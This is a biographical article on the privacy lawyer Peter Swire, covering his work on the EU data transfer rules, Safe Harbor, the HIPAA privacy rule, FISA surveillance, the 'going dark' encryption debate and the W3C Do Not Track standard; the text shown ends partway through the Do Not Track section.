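# Peter Swire: a career in privacy law, from the Clinton White House to Georgia Tech

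## Education and the move from banking law to privacy, 1980–1999

Peter Swire is an American law professor who in 1999 became the first official with government-wide responsibility for US privacy policy. He later helped review American surveillance for President Obama, and he has taught at Georgia Tech since 2013. His career spans most of the big privacy disputes of the period, over medical records, online tracking, intelligence gathering and the flow of personal data from Europe to the United States.

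### Training and first practice

Swire graduated from Princeton in 1980 with a concentration in economics. His undergraduate thesis, "The Onslaught of Complexity: Information Technologies and Their Effects on Legal and Economic Thought", won a departmental prize, according to his CV, which is the main record for these years. Although the thesis was about information technology, his publication list has nothing on computers until 1997.

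A Rotary fellowship then paid for a year at the Université libre de Bruxelles, where Swire took European studies and economics in French. At Yale Law School he was a senior editor of the law journal. He also began a doctorate in law and political theory and got as far as the dissertation. His 1985 student article was about bringing independent agencies into the executive branch. After graduating that year, he clerked for Judge Ralph Winter of the federal appeals court in New York.

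From 1986 to 1990 Swire was an associate at Powell, Goldstein, Frazer & Murphy in Washington, where he represented clients before Congress and federal agencies on banking, environmental and technology matters. In 1988 he published a chapter on the American liability system with Clifford Winston and Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. It was his first publication with Litan, and the two later wrote together again.

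### Banks, borrowers and competing states

In 1990 Swire became an associate professor at the University of Virginia, and the articles that followed were mostly about banks. "Bank Insolvency Law Now That It Matters Again" appeared in 1992, after a decade in which bank failures, rare since the Depression, had become common. A 1993 article proposed changes to the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in the neighborhoods where they take deposits. Two more articles in 1995 examined discrimination in lending and how people become creditworthy.

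One of the 1995 articles has "persistent problem" in its title and "a law and economics analysis" in its subtitle. Together they raise a puzzle. In a simple competitive market, a lender who turns away good borrowers out of prejudice loses money to a rival who accepts them, so discrimination should fade. Anyone who thinks it has not faded has to explain what is wrong with the market.

Swire asked a similar question about governments in a 1996 article on why competition among jurisdictions fails in environmental law. The "race to laxity" in its title refers to the fear that states will loosen their rules to attract business. Part of the article concerned public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Because each person can wait for someone else to pay, too little of the good is supplied. Swire soon applied the same reasoning to privacy. He argued that hardly any customers will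 spend weeks persuading a telephone company to treat its records better, because each would do all the work and get only a small part of the benefit.

Swire moved to Ohio State University in 1996 and became a full professor the next year. He came to privacy through banking law. A fellowship there for 1997–99 supported a project on the law's role in financial privacy, and he was also drafting an article called "Cyberbanking and Privacy".

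### Can an industry police itself?

Congress had made American privacy law one industry at a time. Swire and Litan wrote in *Avoiding a Showdown Over EU Privacy Laws* (1998) that the rules were strict for government files, credit bureaus, cable companies and video rental shops, while most other businesses had none. The country had no general privacy statute and no agency to administer one. The Clinton administration hoped that companies would fill the gap themselves, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked experts whether companies could do so. NTIA published their papers as *Privacy and Self-Regulation in the Information Age* (1997).

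In *Markets, Self-Regulation, and Government Enforcement in the Protection of Personal Information*, Swire began with two pure cases. In one, the law does nothing and companies protect privacy only because careless ones lose customers. In the other, customers have no influence and companies protect privacy because violating it would cost them more in damages and fines than they would gain. Either could work in theory. Swire defined a good outcome as the agreement that a customer and a company would reach if both were well informed and could bargain without expense or effort.

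Markets miss that target because customers cannot see what happens to their data. Swire imagined a customer who gives each company a different middle initial so she can tell which one sold her name, but a company could defeat the trick by checking her address against another database. A company that sells data therefore keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss. As an invented example, suppose a company earns $1 by selling a record, the customer loses $3 worth of privacy, and customers trace one sale in ten and make the company bear the full loss. The company gains $1 against an expected loss of 30 cents, so it sells the record, even though the sale leaves the company and the customer $2 worse off in total.

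Government regulation can also fail. Precise rules forbid some uses of personal information that customers would welcome and permit others they would hate. Vague rules, such as "act reasonably", leave companies unsure what is legal until a court decides. Rules also change slowly, and interest groups can shape them to their own advantage. Swire gave the example of a federal law on cigarette warning labels, which ended up protecting cigarette makers from many lawsuits.

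On self-regulation, Swire insisted on asking which part of regulation an industry would take over: writing the rules, bringing cases against violators, or judging those cases. Trade associations mostly did only the writing. Supporters of a larger role argued that insiders know the business, that professional norms restrain people, and that an industry acting together can build a reputation or a technical standard that no single firm would pay for. Swire criticized most of these arguments. Norms work in small groups whose members know one another, not among corporations trading files nationwide. Experts inside a company have little reason to help competitors write a good code. Industries regulate themselves most willingly when they fear a statute, and their effort is likely to slacken once legislators lose interest.

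Swire ends the paper with a checklist of questions for each industry but gives no data to answer them. His examples come from an imaginary "Internet Commerce Association". In an endnote, he wrote that he thought it more likely that government rules would protect privacy better, but at a higher cost. Eli Noam, a Columbia finance professor whose paper follows Swire's in the volume, had more faith in markets. He expected new electronic tools to let people control access to their data and bargain over it.

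### The European Directive

Europe had taken the opposite course. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection statute in 1970, and by the early 1990s many European countries had laws covering both business and government. Differences in national law hindered trade. In the late 1980s France threatened to block transfers of certain personal data to Italy, which had no such law, and Fiat's French company had to sign a contract binding Fiat in Italy to French standards.

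The European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995, and it took effect in October 1998. It required all fifteen member states to pass laws meeting a common minimum standard and barred them from blocking data transfers to one another. Under those laws, an organization had to have a stated purpose for collecting personal data and could not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. People could see and correct their records and refuse direct marketing. Each country had to have a supervisory authority.

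Article 25 allowed transfers of personal data to a country outside the Union only if that country ensured "adequate" protection. Adequacy depended on the kind of data, the purpose and length of the processing, and the country's general and industry-specific laws, professional rules, and security practices. Earlier drafts had required "equivalent" protection, a stricter test. The article responded to a fear that "data havens" would attract business by allowing what Europe forbade, the same race to laxity that people feared in the competition for factories. Noam thought this threat more theoretical than real. Article 26 listed exceptions, including the person's unambiguous consent, necessity for a contract, and important public interests. It also let regulators approve a transfer if other safeguards, such as a contract, protected the data.

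### *None of Your Business*

In *None of Your Business*, Swire and Litan (1998) examined how large a problem Article 25 was for a country with no general privacy law. They interviewed more than a hundred regulators, officials, company staff and privacy specialists. A draft was online by the end of 1997, as Swire told the cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography, in *Draft book on European data privacy law* (1997). Funders of the Brookings center that supported the work included Citicorp, Visa, AT&T and Pfizer, which is relevant because much of the book catalogs costs to business.

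They read the Directive literally and asked, for one type of data flow after another, whether that flow would remain legal if Europe found American protection inadequate. They could describe the effects but not calculate their total.

Employee records worried the authors most, because every multinational has such records. A company that kept its worldwide staff directory on a server in Ohio would probably need its European employees' consent in advance to include them. Data protection officials told the authors that a blanket waiver signed at hiring would probably not be enough, and a senior European Commission official added that employees must know their data was going to a country without adequate protection. German law might treat even that consent as involuntary unless a union or works council had agreed. A company might therefore leave its European employees out of the directory.

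Small differences between payments could decide whether a data transfer was legal. When a European traveler used a credit card in New York, the bank at home could send the authorization, because the purchase could not happen without it. When the card company processed purchases made inside Europe on an American mainframe, the transfer only saved money and was probably illegal without some special arrangement. Reinsurance had the same problem. An American reinsurer sharing the risk on a European executive's life or health would want to see medical details, but the original insurer already covered the customer in full, so it was hard to call the reinsurance contract necessary for anyone but the insurers.

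Auditors, who read payrolls and customer accounts, had no obvious exception either, apart from a vague one for important public interests. Swire and Litan cited the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which hid billions of dollars in losses by moving assets between countries, to show the danger of audits that stop at a border. They found similar problems with drug trials, travel reservations, takeover bids, company intranets and laptops carried onto planes. Some of these problems arose because the directive let a company process data inside Europe for its own "legitimate interests", unless the person's rights outweighed them, but Article 26 did not let it send data abroad on the same ground.

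Privacy advocates replied that strong laws would make people confident enough to shop online. Swire and Litan were only partly persuaded. Much of the fear was about stolen card numbers, a security problem that encryption could largely solve. Consumers were also a small part of electronic commerce. They spent an estimated $500 million online in 1996, while General Electric alone reported about $1 billion in online trade with other businesses. Swire and Litan thought privacy law was most likely to encourage commerce where the data was sensitive, as with a psychiatrist's notes.

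### What they proposed

Swire and Litan did not want the United States to copy the European law, though they allowed that statutes on health records and children's privacy might be justified. They mainly proposed that companies sign model contracts or adopt codes of conduct, and that European regulators accept these as adequate safeguards. A serious code would need penalties or outside audits, and a place for wronged customers to complain. An American company might agree to answer to a European authority. To limit the burden, they would have exempted low-risk material, such as the contents of an ordinary business laptop, unless it included sensitive data or someone was using it to evade the rules.

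This fits a little awkwardly with the 1997 paper's doubts about self-regulation. Swire had written that industry codes decay when legislators stop paying attention, but companies now faced a different threat, a foreign law that could cut off their data whatever Congress did. He also worked on a remedy, taking part in a project led by the privacy scholar Alan Westin to write model contracts.

The authors proposed an Office of Electronic Commerce and Privacy Policy in the U.S. Commerce Department, which would coordinate policy and deal with foreign regulators but not enforce anything. They had considered putting "privacy" first in the name but decided against it because the initials would be OPEC. The privacy post that Swire took in 1999 was in the White House budget office instead.

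The book's last chapter turned from the Directive to the internet in general. It divided the targets of regulation into "elephants", large companies that cannot hide from the countries where they operate, and "mice", small websites that reopen under another name as soon as they are shut down. Data protection law could reach the elephants, but the authors had no good answer for the mice, and they advised governments to be very slow to regulate electronic commerce.

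European opinion on contracts was already moving toward their view. In 1997 the committee of national data protection officials had expected contracts to suit only rare cases. By April 1998 it saw real scope for them in credit card networks, airline reservations and transfers within a corporate group, though it still wanted outside checks to be possible.

The forecasts were less accurate. In the February 1998 policy brief, Swire and Litan rightly doubted that Europe would condemn American privacy protection across the board. But they thought it "very likely" that, unless the two sides soon found a compromise, Europe would make an early example of some American company or industry, with direct marketing and insurance among the likeliest targets. They dismissed skeptics who said Europe would never go so far. The two sides negotiated and reached the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2000. An informal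 standstill on enforcing the transfer limits was due to end only in July 2001, and the Cato Institute reported that even this date had slipped. For nearly three years, the skeptics were closer to right about enforcement.

The book's catalog of data flows stayed relevant longer than its predictions. Brookings made the book free to download in 2020, after a European court ruling again put transatlantic transfers in doubt. In *After Schrems II and the EDPB Guidance, Lessons from a 1998 Study*, published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, Swire described his own book as still the most systematic discussion of the effects of keeping data inside Europe.

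## Chief Counselor for Privacy, 1999–2001

Swire and Litan had proposed a privacy office in the Commerce Department. In July 1998, a few months before their book came out, the White House was planning its own privacy office. In *July 8th Deputies meeting on privacy*, the presidential aides Katzen and Kalil (1998) told colleagues that it made no sense to run all privacy policy from one place, because the Education Department would always handle student records and the health department would always handle medical ones. But they wanted someone to keep the agencies consistent, advise them, explain American policy to the public and represent the country at international meetings that it often sent nobody to. A small staff would do this from within an office that had other duties. Katzen and Kalil wrote that an office that saw itself purely as a "privacy advocate" would be counterproductive.

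On July 31, 1998, Vice President Al Gore announced a long list of measures on medical records, identity theft and children's data. The last item in the White House's *Vice President Gore Announces New Steps Toward an Electronic Bill of Rights* (1998) made the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responsible for coordinating privacy issues. Swire heard about the chief counselor post at a conference from Esther Dyson, who chaired the body that oversees internet domain names. He took leave from Ohio State and started in March 1999.

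Swire reported to the head of OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, according to *Clinton Names Counselor on Privacy* (O'Harrow, 1999). That office already set policy under the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers the federal government's own files on people, as its administrator noted in *Statement of John T. Spotila* (Spotila, 2000). The new post also covered businesses' use of personal data. Swire describes himself as the first person with government-wide responsibility for privacy policy. O'Harrow, writing in the *Washington Post*, more cautiously called the appointment the first of its kind in recent memory.

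### What the office could and could not do

The chief counselor enforced no law, and his main power came from a review process called clearance. *Why the Federal Government Should Have a Privacy Policy Office* (Swire, 2011) describes how it works. Before an agency testifies to Congress or the president signs an executive order, the draft goes to the other agencies and the White House offices for review. Anyone who objects tries to settle the matter with the drafters, and if that fails, more senior officials decide. A privacy official inside this process can get a proposal changed or stopped before the public hears of it.

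In Nextgov's *Give privacy post some clout* (2000), Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, listed what Swire's position lacked. Unlike Swire, privacy commissioners in most other countries ran independent agencies and could publicly disagree with their governments. Press calls to Swire went through OMB's press office, and he could not testify before Congress because OMB sent only Senate-confirmed officials. He could look into federal agencies but not companies. His office had three people, while the Dutch office had more than 50 for a country of 15 million.

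Schwartz thought Swire's position might have one advantage over an independent commissioner's. An OMB memo had just suggested that Swire would have a say in the budgets of agencies that fell short on privacy. OMB had been reluctant to use budgets that way, and Schwartz was waiting to see whether it would.

### The HIPAA Privacy Rule

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 partly to get medical records computerized faster. Members agreed that privacy protections should arrive at the same time but not on what they should be, so the statute set a timetable. Donna Shalala, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), had to send Congress recommendations, which she did in September 1997. Congress then had until August 21, 1999 to pass a privacy law. If it failed, HHS had to write the rules itself by February 21, 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of the Proposed Rule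 for the Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health*.

Congress failed to pass a medical privacy law by August 1999, the deadline it had set in HIPAA, so the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to write the rules instead. President Clinton and HHS Secretary Donna Shalala announced a proposed rule on October 29, 1999. Privacy groups and industry both wanted longer to comment, so HHS moved the closing date to February 17, 2000, only four days before the final rule was due and too late for HHS to finish it on time.

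The medical privacy rule drew more than 52,000 comments. Swire described what followed in a message that the journalist Declan McCullagh sent to his mailing list, *Peter Swire responds to Jamie Love on medical privacy* (McCullagh, 2001). The administration assembled a team of 70 people from over a dozen agencies to read the comments. It expected a lawsuit, and a court would uphold the rule only if the government had analyzed the comments thoroughly and explained each decision. Almost twenty agencies then submitted their own comments. In the fall of 2000, officials could have rushed the rule out a month or two early, but they kept working because mistakes could harm patients or lose the case in court. As a result, Clinton did not announce the rule until December 20, a month before he left office, and the next administration could decide whether to keep it.

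The rule covered health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that billed electronically. HHS's *Protecting the Privacy of Patients' Health Information* (2000) set out their obligations. Patients could see and copy their records, ask for corrections and get a history of most disclosures. An employer or a mortgage lender needed the patient's specific permission to see a record. For most other disclosures, such as a bill, the sender could include only the minimum information necessary. Each organization had to train its staff and name a privacy officer. Civil penalties were $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for each standard, and someone who obtained records to sell them could face ten years in prison.

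The comments changed the rule in several ways. The proposal had covered only electronic records and paper copies of them, but the final rule covered all paper records and even conversations. HHS also let doctors send one another complete files for treatment, without the "minimum necessary" limit. The biggest change was that doctors had to get patients' consent before using their records for treatment, payment and running the practice. The proposal had not required this, but many commenters, including physicians, wanted it. HHS made such consent optional in 2002, before anyone had to comply with the rule.

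HHS also had no power to fill some gaps. HIPAA did not reach life insurers or many of the businesses that receive records from hospitals, and it gave patients no right to sue. Police did not always need a judge's permission to get records. At the White House's *Press Briefing on Final Privacy Regulation* (2000), Shalala said that requiring it was "just not practical" and that an administrative subpoena, which an investigating agency issues itself, could be enough. David Banisar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group, objected in McCullagh's *How will did the Clinton administration do on privacy rights?* (2001) that the marketing provisions let patients opt out only after their information had changed hands.

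HHS estimated that the privacy rule would cost $17.6 billion over ten years. The White House's *President Clinton Issues Strong New Consumer Protections* (2000) announced a net saving of about $12.3 billion by including $29.9 billion in savings from a separate regulation on electronic claims. Congress had asked for the HIPAA rules to save money as a package, so combining the figures was a fair way to test the package.

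### Who made the rule

Swire's CV calls him White House coordinator for the rule. The best independent evidence of his role comes from that same press briefing. Sally Katzen, by then a senior OMB official, introduced Swire as someone who could answer any question about the effort, then said it could not have happened without Shalala's leadership. Shalala had published the five principles behind the rule in 1997, two years before Swire joined the government. When a reporter at the briefing asked a technical question about medical websites, an HHS official, Gary Claxton, came to the microphone.

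In *Privacy is Peter Swire's domain*, a *USA Today* profile (Weise, 2000), Janlori Goldman of Georgetown University's Health Privacy Project called Swire a gatekeeper who kept the interest groups and agency officials talking to each other. So HHS wrote the rule and was accountable for it, while Swire got the rest of the government to support it.

When federal auditors check a hospital's books, they see patients' records. HHS had no authority to stop prosecutors from then using those records against the patients, so any limit had to come from the White House. Clinton imposed one by executive order on the day he announced the rule. Katzen said the White House had negotiated the order at length with the Justice Department.

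In February 2001 Swire urged the Bush administration to let the rule take effect and amend it afterwards. He argued that if the administration started over, it would have to deal with all 52,000 comments again, and that its industry allies stood to gain from the delay. The administration reopened the rule for comment but let it take effect on April 14, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Information Standards, Privacy, and Security*. Most organizations had to comply from 2003.

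### Safe Harbor

The United States as a whole had little hope of meeting Europe's adequacy test, so the Safe Harbor arrangement let individual companies qualify instead. An American company could volunteer to follow a set of privacy principles and tell the Commerce Department it was doing so, and Europe would then treat its protection as adequate. If the company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could take action against it.

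Commerce Under Secretary David Aaron had led the talks since 1997, according to the Cato Institute, and O'Harrow reported that Aaron would stay in charge after Swire's appointment. Ohio State University's *Law Professor Takes White House Post* (1999) mentions that Swire had already advised Commerce on the negotiations as a consultant. As chief counselor he was also a contact for foreign privacy agencies, and he says he was the first American official to attend the closed session of their annual meeting, in Hong Kong. In his online biography, Swire describes himself as "helping negotiate" Safe Harbor, which is consistent with a supporting role.

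The political scientist Farrell (2003), in *Constructing the International Foundations of E-Commerce*, described the EU-U.S. Safe Harbor arrangement as a new mix of state and private regulation that belonged to neither side's tradition. He thought ordinary bargaining theory could not explain it, because the negotiators had reached, through argument, an option that neither side had started with.

On July 5, 2000, the European Parliament voted 279 to 259, with 22 abstentions, for a report that questioned the deal. Parliament wanted adequate legal protection in place before data could move freely, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament affirms free movement of data between EU and US can only* (2000). The European Commission went ahead with the deal that month anyway. EDRi, a European digital rights group, later complained that Parliament's recommendations had been ignored for 15 years.

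American critics doubted that companies would join Safe Harbor. In January 2001 Banisar counted 12 sign-ups, some from the same company and at least one from an organization that was not a company. It was early to judge, as the arrangement had been in effect only since November. An undated commentary, Praxagora's *Privacy Tectonics*, went further and claimed that Safe Harbor governed only how a website's policy was enforced, not whether the policy protected anyone. That is too harsh, because the principles did limit what a company could do with data, though only if it joined.

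The EU's top court struck Safe Harbor down in October 2015.

### The wiretap bill

The main law on police access to email, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, dated from 1986, when few people had email. In 2000 a White House working group of 15 agencies drafted a bill to update it, and Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, gave a speech on electronic privacy at the National Press Club that July. Swire's CV calls him the group's coordinator, and his biography says he chaired it, but in January 2001 he wrote that he had "staffed" Podesta on the bill.

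The bill would have made it harder for police to intercept the content of emails and tightened the standard for "trap and trace" orders, which reveal who is contacting a person but not what they say. The American Civil Liberties Union and Banisar thought the bill as a whole favored the police. Swire replied that it was highly unusual for an administration to propose any new limits on its own investigators, and that this text had passed an exhaustive clearance process that included the Justice Department. He added that he would probably give his personal views later, which he had not been free to do in office.

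Congress did not pass the bill. Banisar wrote that it had been "laughed out of congress" and accused the Justice Department of pursuing the same aims abroad through a European treaty on cybercrime. He was not a neutral observer, but Swire also reported that the proposal led only to debate.

### Banks, encryption and federal websites

Representative Edward Markey told Weise that Swire had fought hard for privacy in a 1999 banking law and had "played a key role" in writing a second bill, which Clinton proposed in April 2000. The 1999 law allowed banks to merge with insurers and securities firms. It let customers stop a bank from sharing their data with unrelated companies, but not with companies under the same owner. Clinton thought this was too weak. His bill would have extended the choice to those affiliates and required consent before a financial group could share medical data or detailed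 spending records. Congress did not pass it.

For years the government had restricted exports of strong encryption. In September 1999 it announced that it would relax the controls. Swire's archive of official documents lists him at the White House briefing with the attorney general and the deputy defense secretary, and he has said that his job there was to stress how much security and privacy on the internet depended on encryption. Neither the archive's listing nor his account shows how much he influenced the decision. Banisar gave the administration little credit for reversing a policy it had defended for seven years, and said the new regulations were still unclear.

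Swire could get results fastest on federal websites, because OMB could instruct the agencies. Only a few weeks into the job, he wrote a policy requiring them to post privacy notices, as the trade columnist Houser (1999) reported with approval in *The View from Inside*. OMB's director signed the policy on June 2, 1999. By Swire's figures, the share of agencies with clearly posted policies rose from about a third that April to all of them a year later, and Spotila also told Congress that all agencies had them. In 2000 OMB added a presumption against persistent cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor. But a posted notice can still describe poor practices, and Banisar cited government auditors who had found that most federal sites did not meet the FTC's standards for handling personal information.

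Swire also cited the increase in the share of commercial websites with privacy notices, from 14% in 1998 to 88% in 2000. Legislators were watching the industry in those years, so the increase does not test his 1997 warning that self-regulation fades without such pressure.

### How people judged the office

Reporters and advocates mostly liked Swire but had doubts about his office. Weise wrote that praise for him was "nearly universal" but that many people criticized the office for what it could not do. Becky Burr of the Commerce Department said that he balanced privacy against innovation and competitiveness, which was roughly what Katzen and Kalil had wanted. Ed Mierzwinski, a consumer advocate, thought that a Senate-confirmed head of an independent agency would have had more power. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, made the harshest comment, saying that the government had needed a privacy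 official "to pull out at state dinners" because it was embarrassed not to have one.

Schwartz thought Swire had done "quite a good job" of getting the White House to take privacy seriously, but expected privacy to remain a second-tier issue until the country had an independent agency.

When Swire left in January 2001, James Love, who worked for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked on McCullagh's list what he had accomplished. Swire answered with a long list and said that criticizing the administration in public was "emphatically not part of my job". He also said his office had helped amend or stop many proposals that would have harmed privacy. This may well have been its most useful work, but he named none of the proposals, so outsiders could not check the claim.

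### After January 2001

The Bush administration did not appoint a successor. Its Commerce Department continued to run Safe Harbor but, according to Swire, had a less visible role in privacy policy than before. Shortly before Barack Obama took office, the Future of Privacy Forum called for a senior chief privacy officer to lead the government's efforts in its *Consumer Privacy Agenda for the New Administration*. In December 2010, Obama's Commerce Department proposed its own Privacy Policy Office, which would have no enforcement powers.

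Swire supported the idea in the 2011 article, which a law journal published the next year. Opponents said that the FTC already did the job. He answered that the FTC, as an independent agency, sits outside the clearance process. It can sue a company, but it has little say when the Justice Department drafts testimony on email searches, and it cannot promise a foreign government what the Department of Homeland Security will accept. Almost every department also has privacy questions that the FTC never sees, from the Agriculture Department's records on migrant workers to online reservations for national parks. A permanent office would have civil servants who remembered earlier disputes.

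He was less sure where to put it. The 1998 book had recommended Commerce, and he had since written in favor of OMB. Commerce could afford more staff, so expertise would build up even when the public lost interest in privacy. But it would be one department among many and might lose arguments. The White House could coordinate better but never had enough people. At its largest, his own office had two full-time staff and one person on loan from Commerce. He suggested a compromise in which a White House coordinator would borrow staff from the agencies, as the cybersecurity coordinator already did.

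Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group, objected that a Commerce office would let "the data collection foxes" run the henhouse. *Create a Data Policy Office Not a Privacy Policy Office* (2011), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued from the other side that consumers already had an advocate for more privacy regulation in the FTC, while nobody in government argued for the free flow of information. The foundation wanted Commerce to take that role.

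Swire's reply to Chester rests mostly on his own experience, and his main example favors his case. In September 2010, officials from Justice and Commerce both testified on the 1986 email law, after the clearance process had forced them to agree on a position. Swire thought it quite possible that Commerce had made that position more protective of privacy, though he had left the government by then and did not know. On police searches, internet companies and their customers often want the same thing, so a department that represents business may also defend privacy. The example does not address Chester's worry, which was about what companies themselves do with the data, where their interests often conflict with their customers'.

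## Ohio State, the Obama White House, Do Not Track and the surveillance review, 2001–2014

Swire returned to Ohio State in early 2001 but spent much of his time on work in Washington. He was a visiting professor at George Washington University for a year, taught there part-time until 2009, and from 2002 ran Ohio State's summer law program in Washington. Ohio State named him the C. William O'Neill Professor in 2006, according to his CV, though other accounts give 2005.

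From 2001 to 2008 he also worked part-time for the law firm Morrison & Foerster on privacy and cybersecurity. In 2005 he became a fellow at the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, and at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and in 2010 at the Future of Privacy Forum. His first textbook for privacy professionals came out in 2007. He testified to Congress ten times between 2002 and 2008, on subjects including the Patriot Act and searches of travelers' laptops.

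### Secret surveillance law

Swire chaired the White House working group on wiretaps in 2000 and came away thinking that few people understood the separate law on wiretapping spies and terrorists. *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law* (2004) explained how that law had developed and what was wrong with it.

Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had claimed the power to wiretap for national security on their own authority. In 1967 the Supreme Court required warrants for ordinary police wiretaps but left national security cases open. Police could rarely get a warrant to listen to someone like a Soviet embassy employee who might be a spy, because they had no evidence of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 was a compromise that let the government wiretap agents of foreign powers without showing evidence of a crime, but required it to ask a special court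 of federal judges first. The court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side, and most targets never learned of the surveillance.

The government made 319 applications to the secret FISA court in 1980 and 1,228 in 2002. In 2003, FISA orders (1,724) outnumbered ordinary wiretap orders from all federal and state courts (1,442) for the first time. Swire worried that this exception to ordinary wiretap law was becoming the norm. A Colombian drug cartel that controls territory might count as a foreign power, and a street dealer selling its cocaine might then count as its agent. If so, the Justice Department could take many drug cases to the FISA court and avoid the stricter rules for criminal wiretaps.

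The Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, broadened the law further. Investigators had previously needed specific facts linking a person to a foreign power before they could demand that person's records. Section 215 of the new act let them demand "any tangible things" about anyone, as long as the demand was part of an authorized investigation, and made it a crime for the record holder to tell anyone about the demand. Swire pointed out that a single order could now apparently cover a whole database. The Justice Department said in September 2003 that it had never used the section. Swire found this reassuring, but he also thought section 215 should expire at the end of 2005, since investigators had evidently managed without it.

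He asked readers to think of the attorney general they had trusted least and to design rules that would hold up if that person were in office for eight years. He proposed a "devil's advocate" with a security clearance to argue against the government in the secret court. He admitted that an outsider could not judge the details of a classified system, and offered his proposals partly as questions for Congress to ask.

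Congress renewed section 215 instead. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which confirmed Swire's reading of the text.

### The transition and the National Economic Council

After the 2008 election Swire joined Obama's transition team, where he worked on the Federal Communications Commission and FTC teams and was counsel to the new media group. In June 2009 the Center for American Progress published three papers by him on the government's use of newer web services, including one on how agencies could acquire software that was free.

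Swire then took leave from Ohio State to work at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, where he reported to its director, Lawrence Summers. He mainly coordinated the agencies' work on housing and housing finance during the foreclosure crisis. He had written about related subjects, failing banks and lending discrimination, in the 1990s. He also worked on broadband, the allocation of radio spectrum, patents, net neutrality and privacy.

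His contribution there is hard to document. The administration made large decisions in both fields in those years, including starting a program to modify mortgages in 2009. In June 2010, Obama told agencies to find 500 megahertz of spectrum for wireless broadband. Swire claims no particular credit for either in his CV, although he does for results in other posts.

After he left, Swire (2010) listed a seminar on the financial crisis among his fall courses, and between October 2010 and August 2011 he wrote a series of articles on mortgages for the Center for American Progress. In one, he called on bankers to take personal responsibility for "the mortgage mess". In another, he compared mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, with credit bureaus. The comparison is good because borrowers choose neither and so cannot switch when the service is bad. In August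 2011 he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on national standards for servicers.

### "Going dark" or a golden age?

The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in 1999 over the objections of the FBI and the NSA. By 2011 the FBI was warning that it was "going dark". Its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, testified that new technology was keeping agents from getting evidence that courts had authorized them to collect, in cases ranging from child exploitation to terrorism.

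In *‘Going Dark’ Versus a ‘Golden Age for Surveillance’* (2011), Swire and Kenesa Ahmad, who worked at the Future of Privacy Forum, agreed that investigators were losing some evidence but argued that they had gained much more. Mobile phones reveal where their owners are. Calls, texts and emails leave a record of who contacted whom, which conversations in person usually don't. Banks, advertisers and data brokers keep detailed files that the government can demand. Swire and Ahmad asked readers whether an agency would choose the powers of 1990, with easy wiretaps but none of the new data, or those of 2011. They thought the 2011 powers were clearly better, and that agencies complained because people feel a loss more than an equal gain.

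They also noted that American courts approved 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, 34% more than the year before. Investigators encountered encryption in six cases and got the readable text in all six.

These figures are weaker than they look because they cover only wiretaps that investigators requested, and an agent who expects encryption to defeat a wiretap may never apply for one. Legislators could also let the police keep the new tools and require access to encrypted messages, rather than choose between 1990 and 2011. The case against such a requirement therefore depends on Swire and Ahmad's other argument, that weakening encryption makes everyone less secure. Swire (2015) gave this argument more attention, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that building in vulnerabilities would cause overwhelming technical problems and costs.

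Technology companies had an interest in the outcome. The Future of Privacy Forum supported the 2011 work through a project on government access to data. Swire's CV lists more than $500,000 from Apple, Google, Microsoft and others for research at the forum on encryption and related topics between 2011 and 2017.

The police had a stronger case once phone makers began to encrypt data by default. Threatpost's *Harvard Paper Rebuts Going Dark* reported that Apple and Google tied the keys to the owner's passcode, so they could not unlock a phone even under a court order, and that the FBI's director, James Comey, publicly appealed for access. Six cases from 2010 provide little evidence about that problem. Location records may show that a suspect visited a house, but not what anyone said there. According to the Harvard paper that Threatpost covered, however, investigators still had plenty of other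 sources, including household devices connected to the internet.

Erwin, in *The FBI's Problem Isn't "Going Dark." Its Problem is Going Slowly*, called the golden-age thesis "fundamentally correct" but did not think it settled whether the FBI had a real problem. The phrase "golden age" caught on, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, later credited it to Swire and Ahmad.

### Do Not Track

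In June 2012 Swire testified to the Senate on whether industry self-regulation could protect privacy, the subject of his 1997 paper. That November he became co-chair of a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. The group was trying to make self-regulation work by getting advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates to agree on a Do Not Track standard.

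When someone opens a news site, the browser usually also contacts advertising companies, which can recognize the same browser on other sites. If the user turns on Do Not Track, the browser adds a line, "DNT: 1", to every request it sends. A 0 means the user agrees to tracking, and no line means the user has not chosen. The line does not block anything, so it works only if the company receiving it decides to obey.

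The researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Do Not Track prototype for Firefox in 2009. The FTC called for a do-not-track system in December 2010, and by the end of 2012 every major browser offered the setting. Deciding what a company had to do when it received the signal was harder, and Swire was responsible for that half of the standard. The group had to define tracking, decide which companies counted as part of the site a person meant to visit, and list the purposes, such as preventing fraud, for which companies could still keep data.

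Advertisers were more willing to stop using people's browsing histories to choose ads than to stop collecting them. Privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop, because a company that has the data can find another use for it later.

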